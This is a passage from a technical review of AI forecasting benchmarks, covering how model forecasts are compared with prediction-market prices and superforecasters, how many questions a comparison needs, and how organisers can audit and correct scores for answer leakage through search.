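GPT-4.5 came much closer to copying. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and half of them were within half a percentage point of those prices. Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could copy more effectively by looking up the current price. On the August figures, that would raise a copier's index from 70.9 to 72.3, entirely because the price would be more recent.

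A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. Half of the market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, where any two sensible forecasters will nearly agree. One anonymous entry near the top of the ranking was within half a percentage point of the market on 67 percent of its questions, but its developers have not published its instructions.

A better test is whether a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, applies this test to 25 ForecastBench rounds. It fits one statistical model to the outcomes using only the price and a second model using both the price and the forecast, then measures how much more probability the second model gives to the actual outcomes.

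The answer was about 0.1 percent more for the institute's standard runs of language models, and it did not rise between 2024 and 2026. It was about 9 percent more for individual superforecasters in the one round with human forecasters. Systems from outside teams, which often use search, did slightly better than the standard runs, but most of their advantage came from a single round.

The dates of the prices may explain part of the human advantage. In this analysis the market scores 0.131 on 56 of the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus gives the due-date price a score of 0.100 on 57. The scores most likely differ because Vaticinus Research used the older price that forecasters saw. If so, superforecasters who answered days later could add information just by reading the news, which most of the language models in the comparison could not do.

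Alur and colleagues provide evidence that a model with search can add something of its own. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites, so their system could not look up prices there.

| What the forecast used | Brier score on 76 market questions |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model and price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model and search | 0.085 |
| Language model, search and price | 0.075 |

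On a harder set of 322 actively traded markets, each tested on five dates, the full system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. Averaging the system's forecasts with the market's still scored better than the market alone.

These tests were retrospective, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of this and similar studies, does not accept the tests as conclusive evidence that a bot matches superforecasters. It calls for live tests instead.

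### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute based its claim of likely parity on tests that could not distinguish the leading systems from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.41 means that two equally good forecasters would often differ this much by chance. It does not show that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally good, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. The institute says its results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

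The human record covers only 57 resolved market questions and 521 data-series questions. The overall score gives the two groups equal weight, so one market question counts as much as about nine data-series questions. On market questions alone, Dominus's 95 percent intervals run from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi and from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters. If the two sets of errors are independent, Cassi's lead of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.012, more than twice the lead itself.

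Good Judgment replied eight days after the institute's post. Its main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The newer systems also answered entirely different questions. To compare the AI and human forecasts, the institute has to assume that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026.

Dominus checked part of this assumption. The average entrant does better against the market when the price is near 50 percent, so an unusual mix of prices could have made the superforecasters look better than they were. Correcting for the mix moves their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. But the markets may also have changed. If prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, beating them by 0.02 is harder now than it was then, and adjusting for the mix of questions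 cannot account for that.

The published index adds to the confusion because it can change when the forecasts don't. In April 2026, Good Judgment could cite market scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 for the same forecasts, because C had risen by 37 percent as harder questions resolved, and a larger C lowers everyone's index.

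The lead evidently changed because a better-scoring system joined, not because of this drift. An AI system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June, 50 days after 10 May, the date in the name of Cassi's leading entry. ForecastBench makes new systems wait 50 days before it ranks them.

The number of attempts is a more serious problem. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster warns that with enough evaluations, one system will pass the human mark by chance. Suppose 20 systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters, and each had Cassi's standard error of about 0.009. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to lead by about 0.017 on average. The real figure would be smaller, because the systems answer many of the same questions, but it could still exceed 0.0047.

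Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be repackaging market prices. But the superforecasters saw the same prices, and one wrote that a market price of 36 percent seemed about right. Copying prices can explain why an AI system scores close to the market, but not why Cassi's entry scored better than the market.

Good Judgment cites as outside evidence a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system matched the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve cut rates. On a single question like this, forecasting 0.92 instead of 1.00 adds 0.0064 to the squared error. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight scheduled decisions a year,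 so the test is narrow, and it provides little evidence about questions without such closely watched markets.

It is also unclear how old the superforecasters' information was when their forecasts were due. If it was on average six days older than Cassi's, that difference alone could explain Cassi's lead.

The institute planned an autumn round with superforecasters, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI matches top human performance on ForecastBench. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and real decision-makers suggest the questions.

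*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the ranking of individual bots and professionals, the professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Good Judgment says the professionals lead by a large margin, which fits Metaculus's 2025 results but not those from 2026.

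The bots and the professionals answered the same questions, so this comparison is better evidence of rough parity than ForecastBench's extrapolation. It still can't establish which side is ahead, because one day of extra news could give the bots an advantage of about 1.3 points at the rate assumed earlier, which is five times the professionals' lead.

### Matching dates on Manifold

A price can also be much newer than the forecast it is compared with. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about 208 resolved questions from Manifold, a market where people bet with play money. The models had no web search, so their information ended at their training cutoffs. Douven compared each model's forecasts first with the market's final prices and then with the market's prices at that model's training cutoff.

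The table gives four of the comparisons. Each ratio is the forecaster's Brier score divided by the market's. The last column gives the share of questions that had already resolved by the date of the matched price.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Ratio to final price (0.098) | Matched price's score | Ratio to matched price | Already resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 models | 0.266 | 2.72 | 0.132 | 2.01 | 75% |
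| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.273 | 2.79 | 0.132 | 2.06 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.347 | 3.54 | 0.204 | 1.71 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.413 | 4.21 | 0.230 | 1.80 | 0% |

Matching the date reduced the ratio for the average of the models from 2.72 to 2.01. The difference in Brier score fell from 0.168 to 0.134, so the date of the price accounted for about a fifth of the original difference. Every individual model also still scored worse than its matched price, with ratios between 1.61 and 2.64. Douven concludes that the market's advantage comes from combining what many traders know, not just from newer information.

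The conclusion is probably right, but the headline ratio of 2.01 is poor evidence for it. Douven matched the average to August 2025, the latest cutoff among the 15 models, and three quarters of the questions had resolved by then. On those questions, the "matched" price is the market's closing price, set after traders had seen most or all of the news, while the models had to recall outcomes that may not have been in their training data. Most of the models also had earlier cutoffs, so traders still had newer information than the models did.

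GPT-5.4 allows a clearer comparison because 87 percent of the questions were still open at its cutoff in September 2024. Using market prices from that date lowers its ratio from 3.54 to 1.71. The match is still imperfect because some markets did not exist yet, so Douven had to use their opening price, often a default of 50 percent. Leaving out those questions hardly changed the average ratio across the models.

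The models' average score of 0.266 is also poor, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50 percent every time. The study shows how strongly the date of a price affects a comparison, but it does not show how far current systems with search are from the market.

### Scoring against the price at the same moment

Foresight Arena, the test that seals forecasts on a blockchain, compares them with the market price at the deadline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define its Alpha Score as

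Alpha Score = (market's Brier score) − (entrant's Brier score)

A positive score means the entrant beat the market. If the price is 0.60, the entrant forecasts 0.80 and the event happens, the score on that question is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The entrant's expected score is positive only if the true probability is above 0.70, which is closer to its forecast than to the market price. An entrant that submits the market's exact price at the deadline always scores zero.

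When entrants answer the same questions and are compared with the same price, subtracting the market's score shifts all their scores by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Vaticinus Research confirmed this on all 25 of its ForecastBench rounds. The Alpha Score therefore shows whether an entrant beat the market, but it can't show which entrants copied the market.

When entrants forecast at different times, their ranking can change if the organiser subtracts the price's score at the time of each forecast from that entrant's score. The next table shows this with two invented entrants and ForecastBench's actual average scores for the two prices.

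| | Entrant A, day 0 | Entrant B, day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant's Brier score | 0.0820 | 0.0780 |
| Market's Brier score on the same day | 0.0843 | 0.0767 |
| Matched-time score | +0.0023 | −0.0013 |

B has the better Brier score, but only A beat the market price at the time of its forecasts. An organiser should report both the Brier score, which shows whose forecasts were closer to the outcomes, and the matched-time score, which removes most of the benefit of answering later. It is still best to compare entrants with similar lead times, because a price that already reflects most of the news leaves less room for improvement.

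The market price used for comparison should come from just after the evidence cutoff. If an inflation figure comes out one minute before the cutoff and traders take ten minutes to react, an entrant that reads the figure would beat the price at the cutoff through speed alone. Using the average price over the following half hour would remove most of this advantage, though that price would reflect slightly more news than the entrants had. Prices in thinly traded markets can stay wrong for much longer, as happened with ForecastGym's question about a Metascore, so the organiser still has to search for published answers.

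Human forecasts also need to be compared with model forecasts made at the same time. The organiser can do this with a log of when each person last reviewed each answer. If the model ran only once, at the deadline, its forecast can be compared fairly only with answers that people confirmed shortly before then.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Matching the dates removes a bias but not the luck in which events happen. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts an entrant needs before its edge over the market becomes visible. For a market price b, a forecast p and a true probability q, the variance of the Alpha Score on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². A standard test that allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true edge α then needs

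n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α²

independent forecasts. They assume that q is 0.5 and that the entrant typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. This simplifies the formula to n = 0.139/α², which gives 348 forecasts for an edge of 0.02.

The assumed difference between forecast and market should vary with the edge rather than stay fixed at 15 points. A well-calibrated entrant's edge is the square of its distance from the market, according to the formula for fresher information with the forecast in place of the later price. An edge of 0.01 therefore implies a typical difference of only 10 points. Smaller differences produce less noise, and the last column corrects for this.

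| True edge over the market | Forecasts needed if the entrant differs by 15 points | Forecasts needed if the entrant is well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 124 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 619 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 |

More forecasts are needed when questions are correlated. If Foresight Arena's seven questions per round had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the variance would be 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6 times as large, and detecting an edge of 0.02 would take about 557 forecasts instead of 348.

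Detecting an edge takes fewer questions when the questions have lopsided odds, because their outcomes vary less. The width of the superforecasters' interval on ForecastBench implies that about 65 questions like theirs would be enough to detect an edge of 0.02. This explains how 57 questions could produce an interval that just excluded zero.

The same method can compare two forecasters who answer the same questions, with one forecaster's forecasts replacing the market prices. If the noise were similar to that in the superforecasters' scores, confirming a difference of 0.0047 would take about 1,200 shared market questions. The 2024 human round had 90. A new round of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.017. It could therefore show that one side had moved well ahead, but not which side was better if they were as close as they appeared in August.

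## Checking results for leakage after the questions resolve

Comparing forecasts with prices from the same moment does not help if some models had already read the answers. Screening beforehand removes many questions where this could happen, but it relies on estimates of when each answer will come out. Once the questions have resolved, the organiser can check when the answers actually appeared and which models read them.

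### Dating each answer

The audit starts by checking when each answer was published, even for questions that nobody suspects of leakage. The platform's resolution date is not a substitute because it can be later than the publication date. Ma and colleagues asked about a Monaco race with a recorded resolution date of 8 June 2026, but a report naming the top three drivers was published on 7 June.

Release calendars, saved search results and the timestamps of early news reports usually narrow down when the answer became public. For a running total, this is when the published count first made the outcome certain. Market price histories are a useful cross-check. If a price jumps from 0.60 to 0.99 in ten minutes and stays there, traders probably learned the answer then, and the auditor should look for a report from just before the jump.

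These checks show only that the answer was public by a certain time, because an earlier report may exist that nobody found. The auditor should therefore sort the questions into three groups: those whose answer was public before the forecast, those whose answer was not, and those where this is unclear. If entrants forecast at different times, a question may belong in different groups for different entrants.

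### Reading the search logs

A public answer helps a model only if the model finds it, so a useful log contains every query, the results returned, the text of each page the model opened, and the time of each step. The page text matters because a page may have changed by the time the auditor visits it.

In the Monaco case, the logs show why GPT-5.3 Codex did much better with its reasoning effort set to low than on its default setting. On the default setting, it got all three drivers wrong in each of its three attempts, and it answered without searching in the one that Ma and colleagues examined. On the low setting, it got all three right every time. The log of one of those attempts contains two searches, and the second, for the race results, returned the report from 7 June.

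The question counted for 3 of the test's 528 points, so the lookup was worth 0.57 points on the 100-point scale. That is about 8 percent of the 7.06-point gap between the two settings and almost twice the 0.30-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one lookup can reverse the order of two close models.

To identify leakage, the auditor has to look at what the search returned. A query about an event's outcome is not evidence of leakage by itself, since a sensible forecaster may check whether the event has already happened.

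### Labelling the pages and checking the labels

A large test produces too many pages for people to read, so another model can first label each page as stating the outcome, strongly pointing to it, or doing neither. These three labels are enough for most purposes. The labelling model needs the question and the outcome in its prompt, but the prompt should not include which entrant read the page or what that entrant forecast.

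People should then check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged pages, because checking only flagged pages finds false alarms but not leaks that the model missed.

The unflagged results in Ma and colleagues' check could still include leaks, even though a sample of 1,000 of them was clean. If 0.3 percent of the unflagged results were leaks, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5 percent of the time. About 30 more leaks could therefore remain, which would raise the overall rate from 1.37 to about 1.7 percent. Spreading the sample across questions also helps, because one missed page is enough to reveal a question's answer.

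The organiser should decide which labels will disqualify a question before looking at the scores. Ma and colleagues kept the Monaco question in their main results and also reported it separately, because removing questions after inspecting the models' answers changes which questions are scored.

Removing questions for suspected leakage biases the results most when a good forecast prompts the check. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 20 events a probability of 0.95 and 19 of them happen. An auditor who investigates only confident forecasts that came true, and removes them on weak evidence, could keep only the forecast for the event that didn't happen, which has a Brier score of 0.9025. Checking publication times for every question prevents this.

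### Signs in the scores

Some entrants will not supply logs, so the auditor has to look for patterns in their scores. These patterns show where to look for leakage, but each also has innocent explanations.

One sign of leakage is a run of near-certain forecasts on questions that others still considered uncertain. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to 20 events that the market priced at 0.70 at the same moment, and all 20 happen. If the market prices were right and the events were independent, the chance of all 20 happening was 0.7^20, or less than one in 1,000. But the events may be related, or the market may be thinly traded and slow. Near-certain forecasts are very weak evidence of leakage when the market price was also close to 0 or 1.

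Another sign of leakage is that search helps mostly on questions about data releases, which a single page can settle. In *TimeSeek*, search helped all ten models on economic questions and made almost no difference on average in politics, science and financial markets. Leakage would produce this pattern, but economic questions are also the ones for which the web has the most useful partial data.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes a large gain from ordinary research. Without search, models gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.83 that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July 2026. With search, they found reports of a split in the committee at an earlier vote, accelerating inflation, and the governor's comments on future policy, and they lowered the probability to 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate. To distinguish research from looking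 up the answer on such questions, an auditor can compare forecasts made just before the announcement with those made just after it.

The remaining sign of leakage is a sudden increase in the benefit from search shortly before a question resolves. To judge whether the increase is suspicious, the auditor needs to know how models normally perform as an event approaches.

### Accuracy by lead time

In Prophet Arena, where every model reads the same dossier, Yang and colleagues schedule each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the event's closing time. An event 16 days away would get forecasts 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before it closes. Both the models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Several leading models did better than the market at long lead times, but the market overtook them near the end.

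This change does not show in the overall averages. Even after Yang and colleagues excluded the last three hours before resolution, GPT-5 averaged 0.184 and the market 0.187. They measured lead time to resolution, and 76 percent of the events were in sports, where trading can continue during a match. Traders watching the match have information that a dossier compiled beforehand cannot contain.

Slower news is probably not the whole explanation, because the dossiers also included the latest market prices. Models tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market, even when the market price was close to 0 or 1. If the market price is 0.98 and well calibrated, a model that forecasts 0.88 will have an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than the market's, which is the square of the difference between the two probabilities.

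*TimeSeek* follows 150 Kalshi markets, 30 in each of five subject areas. Ten models forecast each market at five checkpoints, once with web search and once without, making 15,000 forecasts. The prompts left out the market price. The published scores compare each model's Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment. The table averages these scores across the ten models and converts them into multiples of the market's score, so 1.00 would be a tie.

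| Share of the market's lifetime that has passed | Without search | With search | Reduction in Brier score from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.01 | 6% |
| 25% | 1.41 | 1.20 | 15% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 1.49 | 13% |
| 75% | 2.01 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 99% | 3.30 | 2.11 | 36% |

In *TimeSeek*, search helped far more at the last checkpoint than at the first. Yet four models beat the market at the first checkpoint and none did at the last, where the best model's Brier score was about 1.7 times the market's. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the decline relative to the market is large and appears in every model.

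Because the study applied its date limits after the fact, the models may have produced the jump at the end by finding genuine news from the final days, or by finding old pages that publishers had since updated with the outcome. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Trailing the market does not rule out leakage either. Suppose that the entire gain at the last checkpoint came from looking up answers, and that those questions were of average difficulty. The models would then have found the answers to 36 percent of the questions and still have scored about twice as badly as the market. A share that high is possible, since in the test described earlier, Google's date filter let through a page revealing the answer for 41 percent of questions.

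The lead time at the last checkpoint also varies widely between markets. The checkpoint falls about 21 hours before closing for a typical 89-day market, half an hour before for a two-day market, and more than three days before for the longest market. An auditor should group forecasts by the hours left until the answer was published, which also keeps late-resolving questions from appearing to have long lead times.

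Tao and colleagues used recorded evidence that stopped before each event and found no late improvement, so a model that keeps up with or overtakes the market in the final hours is unusual enough to investigate. It may have read the answer, or it may have looked up the current market price.

### Repeating the forecasts with less search

The organiser can learn more by running the same model several times at the same moment, each time with different search access. This table shows invented results for Model A on a test of 100 questions, six of which had public answers before the deadline.

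| Run | Invented Brier score | What the increase from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search | 0.158 | |
| Pages stating the outcome removed | 0.170 | Reading published answers (0.012) |
| Search results from one day earlier | 0.180 | Other news from the last day (0.010) |
| Search off | 0.225 | Older research (0.045) |

This breakdown works only if all six answers came out during the last day. If one had been public for a week, the model could still find it in the day-old results, and the third run would understate the value of fresh news. The parts also depend on one another, because a model that cannot find an answer may search harder for other evidence.

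For the delayed run, the organiser has to save the results of the model's queries a day early, because a date filter set to yesterday would again let in pages updated since then. The delay removes both published answers and legitimate late news, so a worse score does not prove leakage. Turning search off removes even more, so that comparison shows only how much search contributed in total.

Rerunning the model without the pages that state the outcome is the most direct test for leakage, but it also leaves the model with less to read. A fair comparison needs another run on the same questions that removes the same number of pages that don't reveal the outcome. In both runs, the model should see no sign that a page is missing. Repeating the normal run shows how much scores vary by chance, which can be a lot, as Milkyway's identical runs showed.

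These tests are practical for models that the organiser runs. An outside team would have to give the organiser control over its search tool, and each extra run would add to the cost. Testing only a random sample of questions reduces the cost, but the sample may include few or none of the affected questions.

### Adjusting a score for leakage

Repeated runs give a direct estimate of how much a live score gained from published answers. Retrospective tests have a similar problem when a model's training data contains the answers, and Zhang and Stadie (2026) offer a way to correct for it in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

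The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. To see how reliable this is, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four still scored significantly better on the older half of the questions, by as much as 0.061, probably because models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff and this knowledge goes out of date. A live ranking can show the same decline without leakage.

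Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's scores alone cannot separate this effect from memorised answers, however many questions the test has. One solution is to look for a sudden change exactly at the cutoff, since honest knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a control model that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes:

leakage = (model's score after − before) − (control's score after − before)

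adjusted score = measured score before + leakage

Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.19. The estimated leakage is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the adjusted pre-cutoff score is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. This works only if both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a Qwen model, the estimate rose to 0.055, but with a better-matched control they found no significant leakage.

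They also tested the method on leakage they created. They trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about the same questions, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes. That copy scored about 0.01 better on questions with one document and 0.063 better on those with 64. The estimate from the change at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the outcomes were "no", so the copy had also learned to favour "no", which made it do worse on later questions and made the change look larger.

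The method does not carry over directly to a live test, where every outcome comes after the training cutoff, so there are no memorised answers to correct for. The proof also assumes a fixed model without search tools, so that later outcomes cannot reach it.

A control is still possible. For Model A, it can be the same model reading day-old search results. Suppose normal search improves the model's score by 0.21 on the six questions whose answers came out on the last day, and by 0.01 on the other 94. The estimated leakage is then 0.20 on each affected question, or 0.012 averaged over the whole test. This assumes that late news that didn't reveal the answers would also have improved the score by 0.01 on the affected questions. If it would have improved the score by 0.05, perhaps because experts publish previews the day before a data release, the estimate falls to 0.16 per affected question.

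One of Zhang and Stadie's formulas also applies to pages that only hint at an answer. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, it removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error. For an event that happens, moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.80 covers half the distance but cuts the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04, a 75 percent reduction. Pages that strongly point to the outcome should therefore have their own label.

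### Mistaking an open question for a resolved one

Developers on Metaculus have also repeatedly reported the opposite mistake, in which a bot decides that an open question has already resolved and submits a near-certain forecast. In ForecastGym, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for pages about the upcoming match. Events it gave a probability of about 0.05 happened 38 percent of the time, which worsened its expected Brier score on those questions by about (0.38 − 0.05)², or 0.11.

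A bot that wrongly treats an event as having already happened can worsen its score by more than a lookup would improve it. If the true probability is 0.30 and the bot forecasts 0.99, its expected score worsens by 0.69², or about 0.48, which is more than twice the 0.2275 gained from a lookup in the earlier example. Because these errors can offset the gains from lookups, a bot can find several published answers and still have an ordinary average score. The auditor should therefore count lookups and these errors separately.

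| | The model treats the question as settled | The model treats the question as open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer public before the forecast | Lookup: drop the question for every entrant | Missed answer: drop the question for every entrant |
| Answer not yet public | False belief or very strong evidence: keep | Ordinary forecast: keep |

The organiser should keep the false beliefs in the score because they are real forecasting errors. Dropping them as technical faults would inflate the scores of the least reliable bots.

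Search can also mislead a model that correctly treats the question as open. For a question about whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September, models that searched an archive gave a probability of 0.40 or less. When they searched the filtered web, unofficial reports outweighed newer official statements, and four models raised their forecasts to between 0.50 and 0.75. The launch did not happen. Across that benchmark, search corrected the average forecast on 41 questions and misled it on 11.

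Developers can reduce these errors by telling the bot the current date and requiring it to cite a dated source before it treats an event as finished. Telling it only that the question is still open could lead it to treat a finished event as unfinished, since the answer may be public before the platform records it.

### A corrected leaderboard

The next table extends the invented example to three models. The audit found that six answers were public before the deadline and that pages strongly indicated the outcome of four more questions. Only Model A found the six answers.

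| | All 100 questions | The six with public answers | Without those six | Without all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.158** | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| Model B | 0.161 | 0.180 | **0.160** | **0.162** |
| Model C | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.176 |

Model A leads Model B by 0.003 on all 100 questions, but trails by 0.008 when the organiser drops the six. Model B also leads when the organiser drops all ten. Adding the estimated leakage of 0.012 to Model A's original score gives 0.170, which is still worse than Model B's 0.161.

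The six questions were harder than average for Model B, which missed their answers, so counting them only in its score would make it look worse than it was.

The correction does not establish that Model B is the better forecaster. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, the standard error over 94 questions is 0.10/√94, or about 0.010, which is larger than the 0.008 gap. The organiser should publish both the original and corrected scores with their uncertainty, and list the dropped questions with the evidence for each so that entrants can challenge the decisions.
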